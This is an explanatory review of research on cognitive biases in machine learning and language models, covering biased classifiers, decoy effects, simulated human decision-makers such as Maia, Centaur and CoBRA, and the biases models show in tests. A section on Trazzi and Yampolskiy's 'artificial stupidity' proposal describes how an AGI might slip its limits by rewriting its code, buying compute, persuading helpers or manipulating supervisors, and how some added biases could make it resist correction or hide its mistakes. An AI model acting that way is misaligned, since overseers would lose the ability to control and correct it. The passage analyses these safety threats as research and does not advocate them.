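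Taniguchi and colleagues later put the two biases into a neural network, according to *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022), a proposal for research on cognitive biases in AI. Manome and colleagues used them in a classifier that stores typical examples (prototypes) and gives each new item the label of the nearest one.

During training, this classifier moves a prototype towards each new example with the same label, and moves it further when the confidence score for that label is low. The biases affect how the classifier calculates this score. With ordinary conditional probability, each guess changes only the guessed label's score, but with the biased formula it can change every label's score. For instance, a wrong guess of "apple" can slightly raise the score for "pear".

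The researchers used four standard datasets of 150 to 351 items and trained the program on 80% of each. When the program saw each training item only once, the biases helped it learn from the first few items. With one prototype per label, they helped only with glass fragments and irises, but with eight per label they also helped with radar and sonar signals.

In another test, the program went through the training data 30 times and was compared with three more advanced classifiers of the same family. The table gives the average accuracy over 100 trials.

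| Dataset | Biased classifier | Best competitor | Weakest competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.8% |
| Iris | 95.3% | 96.8% | 94.7% |
| Radar | 87.5% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| Sonar | 83.3% | 82.4% | 68.3% |

The biased classifier was about as accurate as the best competitor on each dataset. We can't tell how much the biases contributed, because this test didn't include an unbiased version. The classifier could also add prototypes during training, while the researchers fixed the number for its competitors.

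### Is a helpful assumption still a cognitive bias?

Fabi and Hagendorff see results like these as support for their proposal to build human biases into learning systems. Cognitive biases help people cope with having little time to learn, limited brains and no way to copy knowledge directly between brains. Fabi and Hagendorff don't expect such biases to help machines much in stable settings with plenty of data, such as chess and Go.

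It is unclear whether the gains would last with more data. More data reduces variance but not bias, which is why regression overtakes tallying in the employer's case. The spam experiments used at most 1,440 emails, and the 30 rounds of training in Manome and colleagues' test repeated the same items.

The spam filter's correction doesn't fade with more data, because it depends on proportions rather than counts. After a million emails, "casino" would still have a factor of 1.7. This could make the filter too cautious, but it might also keep helping, because "money" and "casino" often occur in the same email. An ordinary naive Bayes filter therefore counts much of the same evidence twice, and smaller factors partly make up for that.

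Fabi and Hagendorff also use the term "cognitive bias" very broadly. They count common techniques such as stopping training early, or randomly switching off parts of a neural network during training, as implicit versions of human biases, because these techniques also make a program ignore information. By this definition, almost any method that avoids fitting noise contains a cognitive bias, so the claim that cognitive biases improve learning means little.

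The spam filter is a better example because its designers copied particular human inferences. These inferences are logical errors, but they aren't errors of prediction if they help the filter sort new email correctly. The clearest name for them is inductive biases modelled on human cognitive biases. The same inferences would be harmful in a program that diagnosed a rare disease from a symptom with many common causes.

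Whether a shortcut helps also depends on where people use it. Fabi and Hagendorff discuss a neural network that learned to classify X-rays for pneumonia partly from a metal token that one hospital placed in its scans. They consider this shortcut rational for the data the network was trained on. But the network was meant to detect pneumonia, and it failed on scans from another hospital. Fabi and Hagendorff expect human-like shortcuts to be most useful when conditions change.

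### Agents that learned to compare options

A human-like habit can also develop without anyone copying it. One example concerns the attraction effect, in which an inferior third option changes people's choice between two others. In an experiment by the psychologist Douglas Wedell, people chose between gambles such as these:

- A: an 83% chance of $12
- B: a 67% chance of $15

Their expected values are almost equal, at $9.96 and $10.05. Wedell then added a third gamble as a decoy. Adding a 62% chance of $13, which is worse than B in both probability and payoff, made people more likely to choose B. Adding a 78% chance of $10, which is worse than A in both, made them more likely to choose A. In about 20% of cases, people's choice switched with the decoy. Many economists and psychologists consider this irrational, because an option that nobody should want ought not to affect the choice between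 the other two.

Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, argue that the decoy provides useful information to anyone who can't calculate expected values exactly. A simplified case shows why. Suppose you can only rank the gambles by probability and by prize. In your experience, probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, prizes are spread evenly between $0 and $20, and the two are unrelated. Of three random probabilities, the highest is 0.75 on average, the middle one 0.50 and the lowest 0.25. The corresponding prizes are $15, $10 and $5. With the first decoy, your best estimates are:

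| Gamble | Probability | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Highest: 0.75 | Lowest: $5 | $3.75 |
| B | Middle: 0.50 | Highest: $15 | $7.50 |
| Decoy | Lowest: 0.25 | Middle: $10 | $2.50 |

Without the decoy, A and B would each be worth $4.44. With the other decoy, A would be worth $7.50 and B $3.75. The decoy changes what you know about the gambles, but you still prefer more money.

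Howes and colleagues' full model combines such rankings with a noisy estimate of each gamble's value. It earned more than a model that used only the noisy estimates. When the researchers removed the noise from the estimates, the decoy no longer had any effect.

In *Apparently Irrational Choice as Optimal Sequential Decision Making*, Chen, Chang and Howes (2021) showed that an agent can learn this habit from rewards. At each step, their agent could estimate the value of one of three gambles, compare two gambles by probability or prize, or choose a gamble. Estimates and comparisons were noisy, and each one slightly reduced the agent's reward. The agent gained 1 point for choosing the gamble with the highest expected value and lost 1 point for any other choice.

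After three million training samples, an agent that could both estimate and compare chose better gambles than agents that could do only one, at every noise level tested. It also showed the attraction effect and two other effects of irrelevant options that psychologists have found in people. The researchers did not train it on human choices, but they did adjust the noise and the costs until its behaviour resembled people's. The attraction effect became stronger with noisier estimates and weaker with noisier comparisons.

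This bias, if it is one, arises from the task. It departs from the standard for an agent that knows the exact value of every option, but an agent with noisy estimates would earn less if it ignored the comparisons. An observer who sees someone switch from A to B when a decoy appears therefore shouldn't conclude that the person's values have changed, or even that the person has made a mistake.

The argument assumes that the options are a fair sample of the ones people usually face. If a shop adds an overpriced decoy to make another product look attractive, the ranking is no longer good evidence of value. The result also doesn't prove that people compare options for this reason. Chen and colleagues' agent usually estimated values first and made comparisons only when the gambles were hard to tell apart, whereas several psychologists think that people rely mainly on comparisons.

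Some evidence from people does fit the theory. In *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016) found that the attraction effect disappeared when the main options differed so much in expected value that even a rough estimate could identify the better one.

Chen, Chang and Howes (2020), in *Implications of Human Irrationality for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that designers should give some learning agents the ability to compare options. This could help a robot that has to judge uncertain options through unreliable sensors, but it would not help a program that can multiply a known probability by a known prize exactly.

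Designers may not need to start from human habits when choosing shortcuts. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* presents a method that models thinking as a series of decisions and automatically finds the best shortcuts for a given environment.

### Human limits as a safety measure

All these designers hoped to improve a machine's decisions. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) instead propose human limits to make a machine less capable. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can handle the full range of problems people can. They argue that without deliberate limits, such a machine could become far more intelligent than people, who might then lose control of it. They use "artificial stupidity" to mean limits that bring a machine's ability at a task down to a human level.

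Some of the limits apply to memory and speed:

- **Storage:** Trazzi and Yampolskiy consider more than 10 gigabytes unsafe, because the machine could then store roughly the whole text of English Wikipedia. They suggest that about 10 megabytes might be enough for general intelligence.
- **Working memory:** The machine could hold only two or three pointers to stored information at once, since people can keep only about seven items in mind.
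- **Decision time:** The machine would take longer to decide when it had more options, as people do. Under Hick's law, a psychological rule, decision time rises in proportion to the entropy of the options, so choosing among eight equally likely options takes three times as long as choosing between two.

They don't want to slow the processor to the brain's frequencies, because the brain does far more in parallel than a processor does. They also accept that limiting the number of operations would not be enough, because a machine might use each operation more efficiently than a brain does.

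The other part of the proposal is to copy human biases. Trazzi and Yampolskiy list 14 and give a short reason for each. The table shows five of them and how each could backfire.

| Bias | Intended benefit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy (underestimating what a plan will take) | The machine can't plan a successful takeover | It starts dangerous projects that it can't finish safely |
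| Confirmation bias | It keeps finding reasons to believe that helping people is useful | It ignores evidence that its help is doing damage |
| Conservatism | It keeps its original values | It resists correction if those values were wrong |
| Authority bias | It prefers conventional values to extreme ones | It obeys an attacker who poses as an authority |
| Spotlight effect (overestimating how many people are watching) | It behaves well even with little supervision | It hides its mistakes more carefully |

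Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge that some of the biases can lead to irrational behaviour and say designers should add them with caution. They report no experiments, so we don't know whether any of these biases would have the intended effect. People have all five, and the biases don't reliably stop them from planning coups or carrying them out.

Human limits are also hard to specify. A complete description would state which questions a person can answer in a given time and what the answers would probably be. A program with that knowledge could pass for a person in any conversation, so Trazzi and Yampolskiy conclude that writing the description is at least as hard as building a machine with general intelligence. They instead propose approximate limits on individual abilities. But a machine that stayed within all these limits might still be superhuman in a way nobody had thought to measure.

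For example, a language model with 10 billion parameters stored at four bits each takes up only 5 gigabytes. It would meet the 10-gigabyte storage limit, even though it can answer questions on far more subjects than any one person.

A capable machine might also remove its limits by rewriting its code, buying computing power online or persuading someone to help. Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest forbidding changes to the code, encrypting it and keeping logs that the machine can't erase. They also argue that a machine with at most human intelligence would lack the superhuman social skills needed to manipulate its supervisors. This last argument is weak because ordinary people often manipulate each other. It also assumes that the limits on the machine's intelligence are already working. Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge that preventing self-improvement may be very difficult and may conflict with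 people's ability to correct the machine.

Competition is a further problem, which Trazzi and Yampolskiy's paper doesn't discuss. A company that left out the limits could sell a more capable product, so no company would have much reason to adopt them on its own. Laws or agreements could change this. Limits on hardware would be easier to enforce than biases, since inspectors can measure memory and computing power directly. Shortcuts that improve performance need no enforcement, but the biases on their list are partly meant to make the machine less capable.

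The proposal also depends on how developers build AGI. Trazzi and Yampolskiy assume that developers will use neural networks to imitate the different parts of the brain, but the leading systems of 2026 are based on language models trained on enormous amounts of text. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also accept that general intelligence may be impossible under such tight limits, and that their design offers no way to make a superhuman machine safe.

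## Making agents err the way people do

A machine can be as weak as a person without making the mistakes a person makes. Modern chess engines beat every human player, so chess websites offer weakened versions, which usually search fewer moves ahead. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, compared 15 such versions of Stockfish, a leading engine, with moves that people had played online. For players of almost every strength, the stronger versions predicted the moves better than the weaker ones. A shallow search therefore makes an engine easier to beat but doesn't make it err like a person. The limits on memory and speed that Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose could have the same result.

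Some designers want agents to make human mistakes. A chess learner needs an opponent that falls for the same traps as players at their level. Social scientists use language models as simulated participants because the models cost less than volunteers and allow a trial run before the real study. Companies test products on simulated customers. Teachers could practise on simulated students with typical misunderstandings, and trainee doctors on simulated patients who forget to mention a symptom. All these uses depend on human-likeness, which is how well a model predicts or reproduces what people do, including their errors.

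### Too rational by default

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested whether learning from human text is enough to make language models reproduce human mistakes. They asked five models what a person would choose in 9,831 problems, each a choice between two gambles. The problems came from a collection in which at least 15 people had answered each one five times. The models answered either immediately or after step-by-step reasoning.

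The table compares the predictions of three of the models with people's actual choices and with the simple rule of taking the gamble with the higher expected value. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement.

| | Correlation with the rule | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | |
| GPT-4o, immediate answer | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, immediate answer | 0.41 | 0.60 |
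| GPT-4 Turbo, with reasoning | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, immediate answer | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B, with reasoning | 0.57 | 0.46 |

When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, it predicted that people would follow the rule almost every time, but they didn't. When the researchers told it to choose as if it were a participant, its choices still had a correlation of 0.90 with the rule. The models' immediate answers were less rational but still not very human. GPT-4 Turbo's answers looked as if it sometimes ignored the probabilities completely. GPT-4o came closer to human choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would do.

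The reasoning runs gave one answer per problem, while the human data are percentages, and this mismatch could exaggerate the gap. But the results were similar when the researchers asked for the percentage of people who would choose each gamble.

A second experiment may explain why simulated people can seem convincing. In an earlier psychological study, people saw 47 choices that someone else had made, such as one sweet over two others, and ranked them by how strongly each showed that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Their rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a mathematical model that assumes people choose rationally but with some random error. GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.97, or 0.87 when the choices were between electric shocks.

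People also expect others to be more rational than they really are. A simulated participant can seem realistic because it matches this expectation, so asking judges whether its answers look human is a poor test of whether people would answer that way.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and later results are more mixed. Bini, Jin and colleagues (2026), in a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often rational answers to questions about beliefs. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that when gambles are described explicitly, people and most language models have similar attitudes to risk and weight probabilities in similar ways. The same model can be too rational about gambles and still move its budget towards an irrelevant figure of 87%. An ordinary language model may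 lack the biases a simulator needs, or have them in the wrong amounts.

### Describing a character

The most common way to make a language model behave like a particular person is to describe that person in the prompt. The description may cover age, job, family, personality and interests. In one well-known simulation of a small town, the prompt described a character called John Lin as a pharmacy shopkeeper "who loves to help people".

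In *CoBRA*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2025) checked whether such descriptions give a character the expected bias. They used the Asian disease problem, Tversky and Kahneman's classic test of the framing effect, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are described differently. In the problem, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. People tend to prefer a safe programme when they read how many lives each option will save, and a risky one when they read how many people will die. Some earlier research suggests that economists are less prone to the framing effect.

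The pilot had three conditions: John Lin the shopkeeper, John Lin the professor of economics, and no description. Each of four models answered 15 scenarios ten times per condition. The researchers expected the economist to be less affected by framing than the shopkeeper, and the shopkeeper to behave more like the model with no description than the economist would. Only GPT-4o Mini met both expectations. Mistral 7B responded much the same way in all three conditions, and DeepSeek-v3 was more affected by framing as an economist than as a shopkeeper. With Gemma 2 9B, the economist behaved more like the model with no description than like the shopkeeper. Given the same description, the models also gave significantly different answers.

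The pilot is a weak test of framing in the usual sense, because each person in the original experiment sees only one wording. In the example that Liu, Shang and Jin give, the model sees both wordings and chooses between a programme that "will save 200 people" and one that "will result in 400 people dying". With 600 people at risk, these are the same outcome, so the question measures whether the model prefers the positive wording. This problem doesn't affect the finding that the same description leads to different behaviour in different models.

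Descriptions are unreliable because a phrase like "professor of economics" doesn't specify how strong the framing effect should be, so its strength depends on each model's training. Liu, Geng and colleagues also added demographic profiles to their gambles, and the models' predictions were still too rational.

Simulating a whole population is also difficult because someone has to choose the characters. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight models invent characters and hold group chats. Professionals such as engineers and teachers make up 10.4% of the world's workers but made up 26.6% to 62.2% of the characters, depending on the model. Farm, fishery and elementary workers make up 40.2% of workers but were at most 6.4% of the characters. Professionals are also overrepresented in books, with 52.2% of the mentions of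 occupations in a large digitised collection.

The simulated chats were also more cheerful and repetitive than two collections of human chats, and early topics dominated them for longer. Choosing the characters from census data can correct the mix of jobs, but it wouldn't correct the tone. Bian and colleagues trace the tone partly to the ratings used in post-training, which favour positive answers.

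### Setting a bias to a measured level

Liu, Shang and Jin built CoBRA, a set of software tools, to replace vague descriptions with a number. The user chooses a bias and a target, such as a framing effect of 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4. CoBRA measures the agent's bias with a classic experiment, then adjusts the agent and measures again until the result is close to the target.

To measure the bias, CoBRA asks the agent questions with five possible answers, scored from 4 for the most biased to 0 for the least. Each question's score is the average of these values, weighted by how likely the agent is to give each answer, and the index is the average across questions. If the probabilities, from most to least biased, are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, the question scores 4 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.05 = 2.95. If a second question scores 3.00, the index is 2.975.

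CoBRA covers four biases: the framing effect, deference to authority, following the majority, and confirmation bias (favouring information that fits what one already believes). It has two experiments for each, so researchers can set the bias with one and check it with the other.

There are three ways to adjust the agent. The simplest is to prompt the model to pretend it has, for example, 35% authority bias, where 0% means never trusting authorities and 100% means always trusting them.

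Another method changes the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers record these numbers when the model is told to have the bias, when it is told not to, and when it gets no instruction. From the differences, they calculate a direction v that represents the bias. While the model is answering, they add a multiple of v to its activations h:

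h′ = h + λv

A larger λ gives a stronger bias. In a variant called projection, the size of the change also depends on how strongly the activations already point along v, so unrelated text is affected less.

The last method is fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. The researchers train one copy of the model on biased answers and another on answers that resist the bias. They subtract the second copy's parameters from the first's and add a multiple of the difference to the original model's.

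The table shows averages for four small open models across all eight experiments. The first column shows how consistently a higher setting produced more bias, where 1 is perfectly consistent. The range is the difference between the most and least biased behaviour on the scale from 0 to 4.

| Method | Consistency | Average change between neighbouring settings | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the prompt | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.57 |
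| Activations | 0.94 | 0.09 | 2.10 |
| Activations, with projection | 0.89 | 0.07 | 1.84 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.86 |

Prompts covered the widest range but in larger jumps. All four methods did far better than verbal instructions that ran from "no authority bias" to "extreme authority bias", which covered a range of less than 0.26 on average. Results were weakest on a card puzzle that tests confirmation bias, where consistency was between 0.43 and 0.75.

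The settings also carried over to new situations. When the researchers set the strength of the framing effect using questions about insurance, agents with higher settings showed a stronger framing effect in the Asian disease problem, for all ten characters tested. In another test, agents read up to 15 gloomy social media posts and then wrote one. Agents with a stronger tendency to follow the majority wrote gloomier posts. When the researchers instead told agents that they had "no", "little", "some" or "much" of this tendency, the results for the four levels largely overlapped.

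These tests compare an agent's behavior with its settings, not with human behavior. CoBRA can set a framing effect to 2.6, but the researcher still needs human data to know whether 2.6 is realistic. Some of the experiments also differ a lot from the originals. In Stanley Milgram's obedience study, people gave what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. CoBRA's version measures whether the agent agrees with claims by supposed authorities, such as a geophysicist who says the Earth is flat, rather than whether it obeys an order to hurt someone.

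CoBRA has been tested with only one bias at a time. Users of commercial models can't access the activations or parameters, so they have to rely on prompts. Liu, Shang and Jin warn that a researcher could keep adjusting a bias until the simulation confirms a favourite theory. They recommend fixing the settings in advance where possible and reporting them.

### Training on human decisions

With enough records of what people did, researchers can train a model to predict human behavior without specifying any biases. McIlroy-Young and colleagues did this for chess with Maia. They used the neural network design behind AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman by playing against itself, but trained their network on games between people on the website Lichess. Maia takes a position and the moves that led to it, and gives a probability for each possible next move without searching ahead.

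The researchers trained nine versions of Maia, each on games between players in one narrow rating band, with the bands ranging from 1100 to 1900. A rating measures a player's strength, and the average on Lichess was 1525. Each version predicted players' moves best near the rating it was trained on, which the weakened engines had failed to do. This means Maia learned the mistakes typical of a level as well as good moves.

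*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate versions with a single network that takes both players' ratings as an input. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe a more accurate successor, Maia-3, in *Chessformer*. On 884,049 positions from fast online games, Maia-3 predicted the human move 57.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. GPT-3.5, a general language model, scored 53.7%, but unlike Maia-2 it was given the earlier moves of the game.

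No model could reach 100%, because people in the same position play different moves. If 60% of players at some level would move the queen and 40% would move a knight, the best single guess is right 60% of the time. An opponent that always made the most popular move would also be less human than these scores suggest. When one player in ten makes each of several blunders, none of them is the most popular move, so the opponent would never make any of them. To reproduce the blunders, it has to choose moves at random according to the predicted probabilities.

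Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to psychology in *Centaur*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments on decision-making, memory, learning and other subjects. The fine-tuned model predicted people's choices better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for the individual tasks.

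Training an agent on human behaviour takes a great deal of data, and the results get worse the more a new situation differs from that data. Lichess supplies millions of chess games played under the same rules, but few other human activities leave comparable records.

### Does a good prediction reveal the process?

Binz and colleagues originally presented Centaur as a unified model of human cognition. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that it is moving towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". A model can predict what people choose without working anything like a human mind, and predictions alone don't explain why people choose as they do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether matching behaviour is a sign of matching mechanisms. Pirolli acknowledges that Binz and colleagues had moderated their claim by the final version, published in 2025.

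Centaur's predictions are still useful to psychologists. If a general model predicts choices better than every specialised theory, those theories are missing some regularity in the data. But two models that agree on all existing experiments can disagree about a new one, so the process matters most when researchers want to predict behaviour under untested conditions.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a chess model that imitates human mistakes. They collected more than a million positions in which it blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. They then trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from the network's activations. The classifiers were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. So when Maia-2 overlooks a threat at a low rating, its activations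 usually still contain information about the threat.

The researchers next retrained only the output layer, the last 8.2% of the network, which turns the activations into moves. At ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Most of the improvement remained when they trained the layer only on activations from the highest rating, so the low-rating activations must already have contained much of the information needed to choose a good move.

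Some human beginners may make mistakes in a similar way, by noticing a threat and failing to respond to it, while others never notice it. A chess teacher would help the two groups differently, but Maia-2's moves could match both. Jiao and colleagues see the same problem with simulated students. A wrong answer to an algebra question doesn't show that the simulation has a real student's gap in knowledge. A teaching method that works on the simulation might fail in a classroom because the simulated student already had the knowledge that real students lack.

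There is also some evidence of a closer resemblance to human players. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that Maia-3 relies more on its later layers when set to a higher rating, and compares this with the finding that stronger human players plan further ahead. The comparison is loose, since relying on later layers is not the same as planning more moves ahead.

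*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) looks for the process behind shopping decisions. According to an economic theory, the setting leads people to see a purchase as either a treat or a practical matter. If jam seems like a treat, for example, they care more about quality and less about price. The researchers had 12 language models choose between a standard and a premium product in settings such as a specialist shop or a price comparison page.

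All 12 models chose the premium product more often in the treat settings, on average more than twice as often, as the theory predicts for people. The researchers then varied price and quality separately in ten of the models. A treat made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality in only 26% of the combinations of model and setting. It had the opposite effect on both in 12%, and in the rest only one of the two changed as predicted.

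A shop that used these models to test its displays might correctly learn that a display will sell more expensive jam, but misjudge how many customers it would lose by raising the price. But the study compares the models with a theory and earlier findings about people, so its conclusion about human processes depends on the theory being right.

Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, compared people's reasons with reasons simulated by language models. They asked 94 Indian women to rate three sunscreens and explain their ratings, then coded each explanation for seven kinds of reason, such as price, safety and texture. Knowing a woman's reasons substantially improved predictions of how likely she was to buy. The simulated reasons often sounded plausible but repeated the product description instead of identifying what had attracted or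 put off that particular woman. The women explained their ratings after giving them, so their reasons may partly be rationalizations.

### An average, a spread or one person

Researchers also have to decide whether a simulation should match people's average behavior or the behavior of individuals. Suppose half the people in an experiment give away nothing and half give away 20 tokens. A model that always gives 10 matches the average but behaves like none of the participants.

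Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared whole distributions of answers. In one game, four players each get 20 tokens per round for ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so it earns the group 1.6 but costs the giver 0.6. People usually start by giving about half their tokens and give less as the game goes on. Teo tried 360 combinations of settings with Qwen 2.5, a family of open models. Larger models and more random sampling made first-round contributions more varied, which brought them somewhat closer to the human spread. But at every model size, contributions stayed level or rose over the ten rounds.

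Teo argues that randomness can't reproduce the structure in the spread of human answers. In another game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. Someone who expects an average of 50 picks 33, and someone who expects others to reason that way picks 22. People differ in how many of these steps they take, whereas random sampling scatters a model's answers around a single level.

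Qwen 2.5 also did not become selfish in the last round, when there is no future cooperation left to protect. But Teo cites a 2026 comparison of 25 language models in which cooperation collapsed in the last round of games with a known end.

In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), Teo goes further and proposes that the gap between people and language models is built into how the models work. Teo argues that people depart from the textbook solution of a game because their ability to calculate is limited, while a model can retrieve the solution from its training text. But one of the fifteen studies that Teo collects as evidence counts against this. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, the textbook solution is never to cooperate, and GPT-3.5 departed from it more often than people did, cooperating 65% of the time compared with their 37%.

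The spread of answers matters to companies as well, because a product's success can depend on the few people who love or hate it. Pandey and Jajoo note that simulated customers tend to give moderate answers. They had a model answer for each woman as a sceptic, as an enthusiast and as someone in between, and averaged the results. This brings back extreme answers, but it gives the three answers equal weight for every woman, however enthusiastic she really is.

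Matching one person is harder still, since most people, unlike chess players, leave few records of their decisions. According to *Matilda* (2026), fine-tuning the original Maia on one player's games improved its predictions of that player's moves by four to five percentage points, but this took at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000 games, Maia without fine-tuning often predicted better. Maia4All, the method in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), needs only about 20 games because it starts from what the model has learned about similar players.

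A program that prepares someone for a match against a particular rival needs this much detail, and so does a tutor that tests explanations on a simulated copy of one student. A chess opponent set to a chosen level doesn't, and a simulated opinion poll can be accurate overall even if it gets every individual wrong, as long as the errors cancel out.

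## Which human biases language models show without being designed to

Ordinary language models acquire by accident some of the human errors that designers of simulated people work hard to add. Psychologists usually test people for biases with short written problems, and researchers can give the same problems to a model.

In 2023, Binz and Schulz tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and found several human-like errors. That year, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski reported that the intuitive mistakes of earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. Kraishan, who reviews both studies, sees this as an early sign that turning a model into an assistant changes its biases.

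A model's wrong answer is evidence of a human bias only if people tend to make the same mistake. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, although it costs 5. A model makes the same mistake if it answers 10 cents, but not if it answers 30. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models tasks from cognitive psychology and found that their wrong answers often differed from people's. The models were also inconsistent from one response to the next.

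### Thirty biases in twenty models

The question about spending more than 87% of a budget comes from a set of 30,000 tests by Malberg and colleagues. They had GPT-4o write 200 management scenarios, such as a clinical operations manager deciding whether to move a drug to the next phase of trials. They then wrote a pair of question templates for each of 30 biases, and GPT-4o filled in the gaps to suit each scenario. Each combination of bias and scenario had five tests.

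The average bias score across the 20 models was positive, meaning human-like, for 24 of the 30 biases. The highest average, 0.54, was for information bias, which is wanting more information even when it can't affect the decision. Favouritism towards one's own group, the framing effect and survivorship bias (judging only from the cases that succeeded) each averaged 0.41. But 12 of the averages were between −0.10 and 0.10, and two were strongly negative. Those two were for the human tendencies to stick with the way things are and to sell investments that have gained while keeping those that have lost. In both kinds of test, the models preferred change.

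Malberg and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's bias and its size or general ability. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) reports that the 45 models tested gave answers consistent with a human bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. In that study, larger models showed up to 39.5% less bias, and more specific prompts reduced bias by up to 14.9%. These are the largest reductions, so the two studies' findings on model size may differ less than they appear to.

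Malberg and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier. Later studies test GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5, but none of the studies discussed here covers the strongest models of late 2026. The results may not hold for those models, especially where bias decreases with model size or with training in mathematics.

### More biased than people in moral dilemmas

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared language models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of 285 Americans and found a stronger omission bias in the models. When breaking a moral rule would have produced a better outcome, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and did so more often than the participants.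 The models were also more altruistic than the participants in dilemmas where self-interest conflicted with the common good.

In a second study, Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could flip when the question was reworded. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception. The researchers then wrote everyday dilemmas, which 404 Media reports were inspired by a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models showed both biases again, and PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that people showed neither.

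*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on a larger set of 218 scenarios, each in two versions. In one scenario, a friend can end the suffering of a badly injured deer by killing it. In the first version, the friend waits for your instruction, and in the second, the friend will go ahead unless you stop them. Someone who thinks the deer should die will give the instruction in the first version and not interfere in the second. Someone who does nothing in both versions lets the deer live in the first and die in the second, which Lee and colleagues count as omission bias. Acting in both versions is the opposite inconsistency, action bias.

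| Model | Did nothing in both versions | Acted in both versions | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

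In each of the three model families with two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias. The rates are higher than for moral dilemmas in general because Lee and colleagues chose difficult ones. They had a language model answer 657 scenarios from the viewpoints of five moral theories and kept those on which the theories consistently disagreed. The eight models' omission bias averaged about 30% on these scenarios and 17% on a random sample of all 657.

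It is also unclear how much of this reflects a preference for inaction. In both versions of the deer question, "no" means doing nothing, so a model that tends to say "no" would appear to have omission bias. A third question, such as "Will you let your friend continue?", would help distinguish this tendency from omission bias, because there "yes" means doing nothing.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' moral answers. They conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgments don't hold. Their result makes it risky to say that a model holds a moral view about inaction, but it supports the finding that a model's moral advice can depend on wording that should make no difference.

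### A human error that most models avoid

Rain and a sprinkler can each make a lawn wet. If the lawn is wet and you learn that it rained, you should become less confident that the sprinkler was on. Psychologists call this explaining away, and people tend to do too little of it. People also tend to change their estimate of how likely one cause is when they learn about the other, even if the causes are independent and they don't know whether the effect occurred.

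Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 models the same 11 causal questions that 48 students had answered in an earlier experiment. Most models explained away more strongly than the students, meaning that once they knew one cause of an effect was present, they judged another cause less likely by a larger margin. Most also treated independent causes as independent, and only a minority shared the human errors.

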